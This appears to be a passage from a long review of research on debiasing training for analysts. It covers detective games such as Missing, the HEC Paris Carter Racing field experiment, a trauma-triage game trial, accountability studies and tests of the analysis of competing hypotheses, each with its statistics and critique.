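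The training interrupted the case six times. Hercule Poirot pointed out a conclusion of Holmes's that might be mistaken, explained why people make such mistakes, and gave a method for avoiding them, never using the words "bias" or "error". For the attribution error, the method was to think of an explanation based on circumstances, compare it with the first impression, and choose the more plausible one. This is better advice than the rule in CYCLES to always prefer the situation, because it allows character to be the right explanation. The trainees then saw a worked example and did an exercise.

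Poos and colleagues tested everyone during a second murder case, without further training, and again on a separate questionnaire with short, unrelated stories. The figures are the share of people's choices that counted as biased:

| | During the second case | On the separate questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution error | 10% with training, 22% without | No significant effect |
| Confirmation bias | No significant effect | Fell from 62% to 45% with training; stayed at 68% without |

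The game had no significant advantage over the text on any of these measures. Players found the story no more immersive than readers did, perhaps because the tests and training kept interrupting it. The game also took about four hours, compared with about two for the text.

The experiment shows that people can improve by reading a story and doing exercises. The readers had the method, the worked examples and the practice, and lacked mainly the pictures and the chance to control Holmes. The experiment does not prove that the two formats are equally effective, because with 40 players and 40 readers it would have detected a real difference of 0.4 standard deviations less than half the time.

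The table shows that confirmation bias fell on short, simple questions but not in a long, detailed case. This is awkward for anyone training analysts, because an intelligence problem is more like the long case. Poos and colleagues suggest that the more detailed story may have made it harder for people to resist their first theory.

Korteling and colleagues describe another study, in which Lee and colleagues compared a game, a slideshow lecture, and the two together. It involved 301 people and covered anchoring and representativeness. The game alone was no better than the slideshow alone. After four weeks, the effects of each alone had diminished significantly, while people who had received both kept their improvement.

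The combination may have worked because the slideshow explained the biases and the game then let people practise avoiding them. This would fit the MACBETH trials, in which players did better when the game included explanations. But people who received both had two lessons instead of one, so a second slideshow might have helped as much. Korteling and colleagues also doubt that any study has measured anchoring well enough to support conclusions about it, so the results for representativeness deserve more weight.

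### Watching someone else play

To separate playing from the rest of the lesson, Yoon and colleagues had people watch a game without playing it. The game was the sequel to *Missing* and covered anchoring, representativeness and projection. Each observer sat in a cubicle with a screen and headphones that copied those of a player elsewhere in the laboratory. She saw the player's decisions, mistakes and feedback as they happened, but could not communicate with the player, who did not know anyone was watching.

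The analysis included 277 people, who took a test before the training and another immediately after it:

| What people did | Average time | Fall in overall bias (*d*) | Lead over the teaching video (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played the game | 58 minutes | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Watched someone play | 58 minutes | 1.86 | 0.49 |
| Watched the teaching video | 30 minutes | 1.52 | – |
| Took a break | 5 minutes | 0.38 | Well behind |

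Observers made no decisions in the game, but they still had a little over half of the players' advantage over the video group. Something other than playing must explain that part of the advantage. It could be the extra 28 minutes, the game's examples, the rules of logic and statistics that only the game taught, or watching a real person make mistakes.

The players' remaining lead of about 0.43 over the observers narrowly missed statistical significance, so some of it may be due to chance. It came largely from projection, the only one of the three biases on which players did significantly better than observers. If the lead is real, it could come from players making their own decisions, getting personal feedback, or paying closer attention because they were in control.

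Observers' final scores were unrelated to how biased the player they watched had been during the game, and observers did not improve more when their player improved more. If they learned from examples, they apparently learned as much from wrong decisions as from right ones, provided the game corrected the wrong ones.

People who watched the teaching video also did well, finishing more than 1.2 standard deviations ahead of those who took a break. That gap was bigger than the one between players and viewers, so for these three biases, ordinary instruction helped more than the addition of the game did. This may not be true of confirmation bias, which the video reduced little or not at all in several trials. Yoon and colleagues tested people only on the day of the training. All three researchers had also worked on the earlier trials of *Missing*, so their experiment is not an independent check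 on that game.

They then ran two online experiments without a game, to separate the effect of explanation from that of observation. About 1,400 people in total guessed the weights of household objects, saw another person's guess, and could revise their own. Averaging the two guesses usually helps. Before a second set of objects, some people read a paragraph explaining this rule, some watched a five-minute recording of someone using it, some did both, and some did neither.

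Everyone learned the true weight after each object, so even people who received no training had practice and immediate feedback. They still used the rule less than people who had watched the recording, by 0.54 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.82 in the other. Reading the written explanation also increased use of the rule, and reading it and watching the recording worked better than reading alone. Practice with feedback was evidently not enough for people to discover even a simple rule. Similarly, an analyst who learns that her last three forecasts were wrong may not work out what she should have done differently.

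### Play, practice, feedback or time

Play has the least support of the four possible explanations for the games' advantage. Readers of the Sherlock Holmes case did about as well as players. In the CYCLES trials by Martey and colleagues and Shaw and colleagues, richer art, richer stories and customised characters made no overall difference. Players in Yoon and colleagues' study found the game more engaging than viewers found the video (3.43 against 2.99 on a five-point scale), but engagement was only weakly related to how much bias remained.

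Time cannot be the whole explanation either, because 30-minute games have outperformed the 30-minute video, at least on confirmation bias. Longer MACBETH sessions reduced confirmation bias more than shorter ones in one of Dunbar and colleagues' trials, but not in the other. The games in Martey and colleagues' trial took 36 minutes on average, only six more than the video. Time may still account for part of *Missing*'s advantage, since it takes twice as long as the video.

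Practice is the most plausible main cause of the improvement, as long as someone also explains what to do. The CYCLES team thinks the frequent quizzes in its game account for much of its effect, because testing people on material is known to improve their memory of it. Readers in Poos and colleagues' study improved through exercises without a game, and Lee and colleagues' participants kept their improvement when they had both an explanation and practice. However, the observers improved a great deal without practising, which complicates this account. They may have answered the game's questions in their heads, or the game's explanations may have been better than the video's.

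Personal feedback probably helps, but nobody has measured its effect separately. The games always combine it with practice, so comparing them with the video cannot isolate the effect of feedback. It does not seem to be essential, because Yoon and colleagues' observers received no feedback of their own and still did better than people who watched the video. Researchers could measure what it adds by giving everyone the same exercises and explanations but telling only half of them how biased their own answers were.

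An agency could therefore probably get much of the benefit from written cases with explanations and exercises, which its own instructors could update more easily than a video game. A game might still be better for optional training, because analysts can quit a dull course, while participants in these experiments received money or course credit for finishing.

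## Does the effect carry over to real decisions? A field experiment and a systematic review

The trials of the games gave people hints about bias that an analyst would not get at work. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tried to measure the effect of *Missing* without such hints. They offered the game to business students in Paris and measured confirmation bias with an ordinary class assignment that the students had no reason to connect with the game. Because Scopelliti and Morewedge were on the team, this was again not an independent test of the game.

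### The race and the two graphs

At HEC Paris, a business school, 316 of 318 master's students accepted free training in managerial decision-making. Each signed up for one of several sessions over a 20-day period and played the training game for 80 to 100 minutes. In one of their regular courses, the students also worked through a business case that was not on the syllabus. Different staff ran the training and the case, and nobody mentioned a link between them. Students who had already played the game when they worked on the case formed the trained group, and the rest formed the untrained group.

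The case was a disguised version of "Carter Racing", a 1988 teaching exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after taking off in unusually cold weather. The student leads a car racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. The team's engines sometimes fail, which is expensive, but withdrawing has a large and certain cost. The story and the payoffs favour racing as long as an engine failure seems unlikely, so the researchers treat racing as the choice that confirms the student's first hypothesis.

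The students get two graphs, one showing the temperature at each race where an engine failed and the other showing the temperature at each race without a failure. The vertical axes have different scales, which makes the graphs harder to compare. The failures alone show no clear connection with temperature, but a student who compares both graphs can see that an engine will almost certainly fail at the low temperature recorded before this race.

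Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a team has run 20 races, and its engine failed in six of them, at 10, 12, 14, 19, 22 and 25°C. The failures are spread across cool and warm days, so temperature seems not to matter. But all 14 races without a failure took place at 18°C or above:

| Temperature | Engine failed | No failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 18°C | 3 | 0 | 100% |
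| 18°C or above | 3 | 14 | 18% |

Suppose also that the team gains 100 if it finishes the race, loses 300 if the engine fails, and loses 50 if it withdraws. If *p* is the probability of a failure, then

expected result of racing = 100 × (1 − *p*) − 300 × *p* = 100 − 400*p*

Racing is better than withdrawing whenever *p* is below 0.375. A student who ignores temperature will use the overall failure rate of 6 in 20, or 0.3, and will race, because she expects to lose 20 by racing and 50 by withdrawing. If it is 5°C on the day, a student who uses the same payoffs but estimates *p* from the cold races will expect to lose close to 300 by racing, and will withdraw.

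None of the puzzles in *Missing* involves comparing graphs. The most similar problem in the earlier trials was judging whether two things go together, which the game did not teach.

### How many decisions changed

The researchers excluded 26 students who were not certain that the case was new to them. Of the remaining 290, 182 had played the game before the case and 108 had not. Among the trained students, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the untrained:

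72.2 − 58.8 = 13.4 percentage points

13.4 ÷ 72.2 = 0.19, a relative fall of 19%

1 ÷ 0.134 = 7.5

If the training caused the difference, it changed about one decision for every seven or eight people trained. That is a useful effect for an hour and a half of training, but most of the trained students still made the wrong choice. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 24 percentage points, or from one changed decision for every 40 people trained to one for every four.

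The difference corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.33. This is far smaller than the immediate falls in bias on the game's own questionnaires, but close to the players' lead over video viewers after eight weeks. It is also similar to the average effect of 0.26, on a nearly identical measure, that Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) found across 54 randomised trials of debiasing training in educational settings, with 10,941 participants.

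*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported that trained students were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option, so many accounts of the experiment give that larger figure. The two percentages do not yield a 29% reduction. The abstract on the publisher's website now gives 19%, apparently without a separate correction notice, and a review published in August 2021 already used the lower figure. The 29% figure still appears in the version that Sellier and colleagues deposited in a university archive and in a popular article they published in 2024.

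### Whether the groups were alike

Students picked their own sessions rather than being assigned at random, and they counted as trained if their session came before the case. Organised or enthusiastic students may have signed up for early sessions, and they might have made better decisions without any training. Excluding the 22 of the 108 untrained students who had signed up but never came did not substantially change the results.

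The timing also varied between classes. Fifty-seven of the trained students took the case 43 to 52 days after the game. The training sessions all took place within 20 days, so by then everyone in those students' classes who was going to play had already played. The untrained students they were compared with must therefore have come from other classes, apart from any who had missed their session. The reported analyses do not adjust for class or degree programme. This makes the comparison less like a randomised trial, but it does not explain the result, because the trained students who took the case sooner did slightly better (56.8% raced).

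On a three-question test of whether people stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer, trained students averaged 2.44 and untrained students 2.18. The trained group may have been more reflective from the start, or the game may have made them so, since the students took the test after the case. When Sellier and colleagues adjusted for test scores, gender, work experience, English proficiency and grades, the estimated odds of racing were 43% lower among trained students, compared with 45% before the adjustment. Test scores did not predict who would race, so the difference in scores probably explains little of the training's effect. Motivation could still explain some of it, since the researchers did not measure motivation.

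Their better reply is to compare only students who played shortly before or shortly after the case. Someone who played on Monday and someone who played on Wednesday probably differ less than people who signed up weeks apart. If early and late volunteers were different kinds of people, the effect should shrink as the window narrows, but it grew:

| When students played | Trained students | Untrained students | Trained who raced | Untrained who raced |
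|---|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 182 | 108 | 58.8% | 72.2% |
| Within 3 days of the case | 50 | 44 | 48.0% | 72.7% |
| Within 2 days | 50 | 25 | 48.0% | 76.0% |
| Within 1 day | 36 | 14 | 50.0% | 85.7% |

This is fairly good evidence that keen students do not account for the whole difference. But the three narrow windows contain many of the same people, so they are not three separate confirmations. The smallest comparison depends on 14 untrained students, 12 of whom raced. If one more of them had withdrawn, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

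It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between students trained up to 11 days before the case and those trained 43 to 52 days before it, and concluded that the effect had not weakened. The narrow windows also allow a split at three days. Of the 50 students who played within three days before the case, 24 (48%) raced, compared with 83 of the 132 (63%) who played earlier. The second rate is nine points below that of the untrained group, a gap that could easily be due to chance, so the effect may have faded within days. This split is only a warning, because the difference between the 50 and the 132 could also be due to chance.

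Finally, the researchers did not preregister their analysis, that is, publish a plan for it before seeing the data. Researchers who choose exclusions and comparisons afterwards can favour a positive result without intending to. This study left less room for that than many do, because the case had one obvious outcome and the main test simply compared two groups. The researchers also made their data public. Still, the main result was only moderately strong (*p* = .022), so a preregistered repeat with random assignment would add a great deal.

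### Better reasoning or more caution

The students explained their decisions in writing, and two coders who did not know who had been trained sorted each statement into arguments for racing, arguments against it and neutral remarks. Trained students gave an average of 1.45 arguments for racing, compared with 2.07 for untrained students. Trained students also gave an average of 1.23 arguments against racing, compared with 1.08 for untrained students, but this difference was not significant.

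This pattern is surprising because *Missing* teaches players to look for evidence against their hypothesis. If students had applied that lesson directly, they should have found more reasons to withdraw. Instead, they seem to have produced fewer reasons to race. Perhaps they gave less weight to the attractive payoffs, or stopped collecting support for a choice they already liked.

The arguments may also have followed from the decisions. Sellier and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has decided to withdraw will write down fewer reasons for racing. A statistical model using the two counts and the training predicted the decisions closely, scoring 0.89 on a measure of fit that normally runs from 0 to 1, as one would expect if students chose their reasons to match their decisions. The finding that the fall in supporting arguments accounts for the training's effect may therefore come partly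 from measuring the decision twice.

The coders also rated how much each student used temperature in the argument, and found no difference between the groups. The researchers take this to mean that both groups read the case with similar care. The result also gives no sign that trained students paid more attention to the decisive evidence. The rating was crude, though, because a student could score highly by mentioning temperature only to dismiss it.

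Training might simply have made students more cautious. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, whichever option they chose. When the researchers adjusted for confidence, the training's effect on the decision remained but was only just significant (*p* = .047). The adjustment does not rule out caution as the explanation, because a cautious person can be very confident that withdrawing is right.

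In their popular article, *Rewiring decision-making* (2024), the three researchers argue that the experiment addresses the concern that training makes people overcorrect, because trained students chose the better option more often. But in this case the better option also went against the students' first inclination. A student who had learned only to distrust attractive plans would have withdrawn too. Researchers could test for this with a second version of the case, in which the team had also run plenty of cold races without trouble and racing was the right choice. If trained students also withdrew from that race more often than untrained students, the game would have made them more cautious without making them better judges of evidence.

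### The attribution error

The researchers measured the fundamental attribution error only with the Neglect of External Demands scale, not with a decision. After the case, 225 of the students completed the scale on paper. Trained students averaged 2.38 out of 7 and untrained students 3.09, a difference of *d* = 0.63.

This is a medium effect, and most of these students had played days or weeks earlier, so the result supports the laboratory evidence on retention. It is not evidence that the students judged real people any better. The untrained students scored well below the average of 4.08 among the Americans who helped test the scale, so training had less bias to reduce. As the study of confessions suggested, a lower score can also reflect overcorrection.

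### One real test of transfer among 12 papers

Korteling and colleagues searched four databases for research on whether debiasing lasts and transfers. They found 52 articles, 12 of which met their standards. They counted a study as evidence of retention only if it measured bias at least two weeks after the training. For transfer, it had to measure real behaviour in a new and realistic situation, among people who had not been told they were being tested for bias.

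All 12 papers measured retention, but only Sellier and colleagues' experiment met the standard for transfer. In another of the papers, Aczel and colleagues (2015) came closer to measuring transfer than a bias questionnaire would, by asking participants four weeks after the training whether they remembered deciding anything differently because of it. Of those who had practised seeing analogies between situations, 58% said yes for one group of biases, compared with 32% of those who had only learned about the biases and how to avoid them. Korteling and colleagues rejected this as a test of transfer because people may misremember why they decided something.

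The reviewers found insufficient evidence that debiasing training would substantially improve people's decisions in real life. That is a fair description of the research at the time. Eleven of the 12 papers dealt with games or videos, they covered much the same biases and methods, and most of the research came from the Sirius programme. The reviewers also considered two weeks a lenient test of retention and called for studies lasting at least a year. They noted that other researchers might have tested transfer, found nothing and never published. The shortage of studies leaves the effect on real decisions uncertain, but it does not show that the training fails.

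Few researchers have tested debiasing in the field. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments published between 1986 and 2022. Only five of the 32 that tested training, warnings or feedback took place in the field, compared with 22 of the 62 that tested changes in how a choice is presented. Changing a form and counting what people choose is easier than training people and tracking their decisions at work.

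### Whether players learn only a trick

Korteling and colleagues also doubt that the Paris students became less biased in general. They suggest that the game may teach a "trick", a rule to look for disconfirming evidence whenever someone presents a hypothesis to test. A person could learn this rule and still remember, interpret and favour information in ways that suit their beliefs.

The objection is a reasonable criticism of the measurement, because the case tests only one decision, but it explains what the students did less well. Nobody gave them a hypothesis to test or told them that bias was involved, and the race did not resemble the game's puzzles. If they had been following a rule to look for disconfirming evidence, they should also have given significantly more arguments against racing, but they did not. If they had learned a trick, it was more likely a general suspicion of the attractive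 option.

A learned rule can also be valuable. An engineer who always compared failures with successes before drawing a conclusion would make better decisions even if her intuitions stayed the same. For an employer, it matters more how many situations the rule covers, whether people remember it unprompted, and how often it misleads them. One experiment with one case can provide little evidence about any of these.

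The share of students who raced was about 19% lower, in relative terms, among those who had been trained. The reviewers misread this figure as the share of student participants who showed transfer, and part of their argument is that 19% is too few to be substantial. If the training caused the difference and pushed nobody towards racing, it changed the decision of about 13% of all the trained students, or 19% of those who would otherwise have raced. The other 28% of trained students would have withdrawn anyway, so this case could not show whether they had learned anything. The effect is modest on either calculation, but a modest effect on one yes-or-no decision does not show that people learned only a trick, because a general improvement in reasoning could produce the same figures.

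### Field tests since the review

The strongest later evidence that a game can change professional decisions comes from medicine and concerns a different kind of error. Doctors in smaller emergency departments must decide whether to transfer an injured patient to a specialist trauma centre. They often fail to transfer severely injured older people, an error known as undertriage. *Night Shift*, an adventure game, is meant to correct the mental shortcut of judging patients by how closely they match a typical case of severe injury. The same shortcut misled people about the engineers and lawyers.

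HealthDay's *Video game training may improve guideline-concordant trauma triage* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 800 emergency physicians, covering 41,073 injured patients aged 65 or over. Half played the video game for two hours and then for 20 minutes every quarter, while the other half received only their usual education. According to ReachMD, physicians in the game group failed to transfer 49% of their severely injured patients over the following year, compared with 57% in the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they transferred people with minor injuries, or in how many patients died or returned to hospital within 30 days.

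The eight-point difference amounts to about one more correct transfer for every 12 or 13 severely injured patients. As in Paris, the training helped, but about half of the decisions were still wrong. The evidence is much stronger than in the business case because the researchers assigned physicians at random and examined decisions about real patients. They also named their main outcome in advance in a published protocol, *Using a theory-based, customized video game as an educational tool*.

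The trial of *Night Shift* does not show that *Missing*, a detective game about a missing neighbour, would improve analysts' reports on subjects such as a foreign army. *Night Shift* trains doctors for one decision they make repeatedly, whereas *Missing* is meant to teach a habit that people can apply to any problem. An agency could conclude from the trial that it should build training around the judgements its own analysts make repeatedly.

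In a related study, *An Educational Video Game in Trauma Triage at Nontrauma Centers*, Mohan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2025) examined what the game had changed by giving the physicians up to 36 simulated cases soon after the first session. Undertriage was 22% among players and 38% among the others. A doctor can reduce undertriage by getting better at telling severe injuries from minor ones or by transferring patients on weaker signs of severe injury. The researchers estimated these separately and found that players were slightly better at telling the injuries apart (*d* = 0.2) and considerably more willing to transfer (*d* = 0.6). Players also made more unnecessary transfers in the simulation, where 39% of the patients they transferred had minor injuries, compared with 34% in the other group.

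Greater willingness to transfer patients may be what hospitals need, if missing a severe injury does more harm than an unnecessary journey. But it reflects a change in how doctors weigh those two mistakes more than better judgement. The Paris students may have changed in the same way, by withdrawing on weaker evidence of danger. Mohan and colleagues could distinguish better judgement from a greater willingness to transfer because their simulation included patients who should not have been transferred. Sellier and colleagues had no race that students should have entered, so they could not check whether the students' judgement had improved or they had only become more cautious.

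Two recent experiments on confirmation bias itself are less encouraging, and neither is a field test. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (January 2026), 293 people judged an innocent suspect's guilt in a police case. Telling them to focus on the evidence, to try to prove themselves wrong, or to do both did not make their judgements more accurate. The researchers suggest that the instructions were too brief. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) describes a workshop for students and practitioners on three biases that affect software design. Anchoring and optimism bias fell significantly compared with a control group, but the fall in confirmation bias was not significant.

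A result from schools is more hopeful and closer to the problem of the two graphs. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (2024) tested a programme that teaches high school students not to see a cause where there is none. Six months later, the researchers found an effect on a task with a different set-up and content from the earlier one. Researchers still set the task, but the follow-up was much longer than in any trial of the Sirius games described here.

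None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts. Sellier and colleagues write that *Missing* has been used to reduce bias in analysts working for the US government, but they give no figures on how those analysts' judgements changed.

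## Training and structured methods without games

Instead of using a game, an agency that wants less biased reports can give its analysts a sentence of advice, teach them in a classroom, make them justify their judgements, or require them to follow a set procedure. Researchers have tested each of these methods, and have tested one of the procedures on working analysts.

### Considering the opposite

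The simplest remedy is a short instruction. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this approach in two experiments with 150 people, reported in *Considering the opposite*. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty judged conflicting studies of its effects, as in the 1979 experiment. The researchers asked some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to check at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. The second experiment examined how people test an impression of someone's personality. In both, asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be fair.

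Asking people to be fair does little if they think they already are. Considering the opposite gives them a specific question to answer, one close to the question people leave out when they misjudge diagnosticity. The analyst who counts fuel depots as a sign of attack would have to ask how she would read the same images if she had expected an exercise.

The death penalty experiment does not show that people reached more accurate conclusions, because the question had no agreed right answer. In the 2026 experiment with the police case, the suspect was innocent, so conclusions could be checked, but a brief instruction to try to prove oneself wrong did not help. Lord and colleagues' instruction was more specific and applied to each step of the evaluation, which may explain the difference.

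Experts can benefit from the same technique. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in 2000 that experts who listed arguments against a suggested figure were less influenced by it, although their study tested anchoring. Asking for too many counterarguments can backfire, perhaps because someone who struggles to think of a tenth reason concludes that the case against her view is weak.

### Three hours in a classroom

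Outside an experiment, people have to remember such advice without being prompted. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, tried to teach people to do this by analogy. People who compare two cases that look different but contain the same mistake may notice the mistake and recognise it in a third. In earlier work in business education, management students who compared cases were nearly three times as likely to apply a bargaining principle in an actual negotiation as students who only read the cases.

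The researchers randomly divided 154 Hungarian students into two trained groups of 50 and an untrained group of 54. The training took three hours and covered ten biases. Each trained group learned about some of the biases from a presentation with examples and advice. For the other biases, they also looked for the mistake that different stories had in common, recalled making it themselves, and planned what to do next time. All the students answered a questionnaire the day before the training and another four weeks after it.

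Only the training by analogy had a detectable effect, and only on a combined score for four statistical errors, such as forgetting that small samples vary more than large ones. Neither kind of training detectably reduced framing, anchoring, overconfidence or two other biases. The course did not cover the attribution error, or confirmation bias by name. But one of the four statistical errors was misjudging whether two things are correlated, which Morewedge and colleagues count as a form of confirmation bias. That error did not fall significantly when the researchers analysed it separately.

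The three hours of training appear to have achieved little, but the evidence for this is weak. The questionnaire tested each bias with a single task, scored right or wrong. With 50 people in each group, a comparison based on one such task would miss a rise from 30% to 50% correct nearly half the time. The students also weren't tested on the day of the training, so they may have learned the lesson and forgotten it, or never learned it. Makay, in *Cognitive debiasing in college environment*, did test people on the day and reports that a 40-minute lecture reduced two other biases both immediately and eight weeks later.

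### Having to justify a judgement

An employer can also require people to justify their conclusions. In 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether this reduces the fundamental attribution error, using an essay task like Jones and Harris's but about affirmative action. He told some participants before they read the essay that they would have to justify their impressions of the writer. He told others only after they had read it, and a third group did not have to justify anything.

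Participants who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their judgments took significantly more account of whether the writer had chosen the side. Those who found out only after seeing the evidence made the fundamental attribution error, as did those who did not have to justify anything. Both groups that had to justify their judgments had the same reason to answer cautiously, so caution alone cannot explain the difference between them. Tetlock concluded that people who expected to justify themselves had taken in the evidence differently from the start.

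Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999) found a limit to this effect in *Judgeability Concerns*. They told 80 students that someone had been required to write an essay against euthanasia or against the closing of coal mines, but did not show them the essay. On a scale from 1 (the writer is totally against) to 13 (totally in favour), students who expected an interview about their answers rated the writer's true attitude at 5.6 on average, compared with 4.55 for the others. Their average was closer to the midpoint of 7, where someone who refused to guess would have answered. But in further studies where students could read the essay, accountability alone did not remove the bias. This conflicts with Tetlock's result and matters for analysts, who usually have a leader's speeches to read.

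Accountability can also make judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, gave 160 students facts about a person and asked them to predict something about that person, such as a grade average. Study time is useful evidence about grades, and people who learn only that a student studies 31 hours a week predict high ones. If they also learn that he plays tennis and thinks of himself as cheerful, they move their prediction towards the average, although these facts have no bearing on his grades. Students who expected to justify their predictions did this more than the others. They also made more use of extra facts that were relevant, so accountability led them to use more evidence without making them better at telling which evidence was useful.

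Analysts read a great deal of irrelevant material. In the battlefield exercise with army analysts, nine of every 15 reports were neutral. An analyst who feels she must account for all the neutral reports could end up less certain than the other six justify. On other tasks, the extra care helps. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987), people predicted how others had answered a personality test, and those held accountable made more accurate predictions with more realistic confidence.

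Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said it helps only when people know in advance that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know, and when they do not feel pressed to defend what they have already said. Few offices meet all these conditions, because employees usually know roughly what their managers think. *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study of advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, even if other information was more accurate.

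### The analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known procedure for intelligence work is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer developed to counter confirmation bias. After the intelligence failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq's weapons, a 2004 US law made such structured techniques compulsory in intelligence work. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) describe ACH in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. The analyst lists rival hypotheses in columns and items of evidence in rows, then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). She adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis, and the one with the fewest points against it ranks as the most likely.

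For the general's brigades at the border, the matrix might look like this:

| Report | Attack | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel depots | 2 | 2 |
| Field hospitals | 2 | 2 |
| Radio traffic | 2 | 2 |
| Leave not cancelled | −1 | 1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −1 | 0 |

The matrix favors the exercise over an attack, which agrees with the attack probability of 0.32 calculated earlier. Filling in the matrix requires her to compare each report with both explanations, and she can see that the first three rows do not help her choose.

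The scoring rule ignores evidence that supports one hypothesis without contradicting the other. Suppose three more independent reports arrive, each with a probability of 0.9 before an attack and 0.45 during an exercise. The analyst rates each report 2 for an attack and 0 for an exercise. Only negative ratings count, so the totals stay at −1 for an attack and 0 for an exercise, and the exercise still ranks first. By Bayes' rule, each report doubles the odds of an attack, so all three raise them from 0.47 to about 3.8, a probability of 0.79.

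ACH also has no clear definition of "consistent". Mandel and colleagues point out that the word could refer to the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two resemble each other. This ambiguity leaves room for confirmation bias. An analyst who is sure an attack is coming may reason that a cunning general would let his soldiers keep their leave to hide his plans, and so rate the report of their leave 0. The only evidence against her theory then adds nothing to the total. A colleague can at least see and challenge the rating, which is harder with a judgement she never wrote down.

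### Testing ACH on analysts

The first experiment with intelligence professionals was the 24-person study described earlier, which Lehner and colleagues published in a journal in 2008. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that ACH reduced confirmation bias only among participants without experience of analysis, partly because the experienced participants were less biased to begin with. ACH did not seem to make either group more willing to change hypotheses.

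Dhami, Belton and Mandel ran a larger experiment with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half, chosen at random, received a half-day of ACH training before the task. The other half trained afterwards and could use any method they liked on the task. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each feature was in each tribe.

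Because the analysts had all the figures, anyone can calculate the right answer. The figures also show how ACH handles them. In the bottom row of this table, a fact about the man scores −2 for a tribe if only 10% of its members share it, −1 if 25% do, and nothing negative if 40% or more do:

| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
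| Probability, ignoring population shares | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |
| Correct probability | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |
| Sum of negative ratings | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

With these ratings, ACH produces a four-way tie, although one tribe is almost six times as probable as another. If an analyst also gives −1 when 40% of a tribe share the feature, Dengo drops to −9 and comes last, although it is the second most probable tribe. Both rating rules are reasonable readings of the instructions. The second row shows that without the population shares, even a perfect calculation would favour Acanda, the least probable tribe.

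The ACH procedure does not tell analysts to use such shares, and most of those who followed it did not:

| | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the facts were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Neither group did much better than the one in four they would have got right by guessing. The training did change how people worked, since far more of the ACH group thought about diagnosticity. One analyst in that group relied only on supporting evidence, compared with four of the 20 untrained analysts whose method was clear, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence, and only one applied a scoring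 rule consistently. So the experiment partly tested ACH as busy people use it, which is how an agency's analysts would use it.

Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave. The ACH group better judged how useful each fact was, but the untrained group was slightly more accurate overall. The matrix apparently helped analysts see which evidence mattered, but they lost that benefit when they combined the evidence.

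Other tests have not shown a benefit from ACH either. Whitesmith, in a 2019 experiment and a 2020 book, found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), participants using ACH gave weight to evidence that did not help distinguish between the hypotheses, an error the matrix is supposed to prevent. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) could not show that ACH reduces bias towards guilt, because participants had no such bias and favoured evidence of innocence with or without ACH.

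These experiments may underrate ACH. The British analysts received a complete list of hypotheses, but in practice an analyst has to think of them herself. If ACH helps mainly by making her write down "routine exercise" as well as "attack", an experiment that supplies both hypotheses cannot detect that benefit. However, she could get the same benefit by writing both hypotheses on a blank page, without the ratings or the arithmetic.

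Two other methods did better with analysts. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, then averaged the results across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. If someone's four probabilities add up to 140%, the simplest such adjustment divides each by 1.4. Averaging works because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. Averaging would have helped less with Iraq, where most analysts were wrong in the same direction.

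The second method teaches analysts to work out probabilities with a tree of whole numbers. In research Mandel published in 2015, analysts' judgements became more consistent after this instruction. Suppose 10 of every 100 people in a town belong to a militia, and 8 of those 10 own a radio, as do 18 of the other 90. A radio owner then has an 8 in 26 chance of belonging to the militia. The tree starts with the number of people in each group, so it is hard to leave out the figure that most of the ACH group ignored.

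### Training scored on real events

An agency ultimately wants accurate judgement, which Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock measured directly in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). They used a four-year series of forecasting tournaments, funded by the US intelligence community, in which volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events around the world. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour. It taught them to start with how often similar events had happened, combine several estimates, and watch for errors such as overconfidence and confirmation bias.

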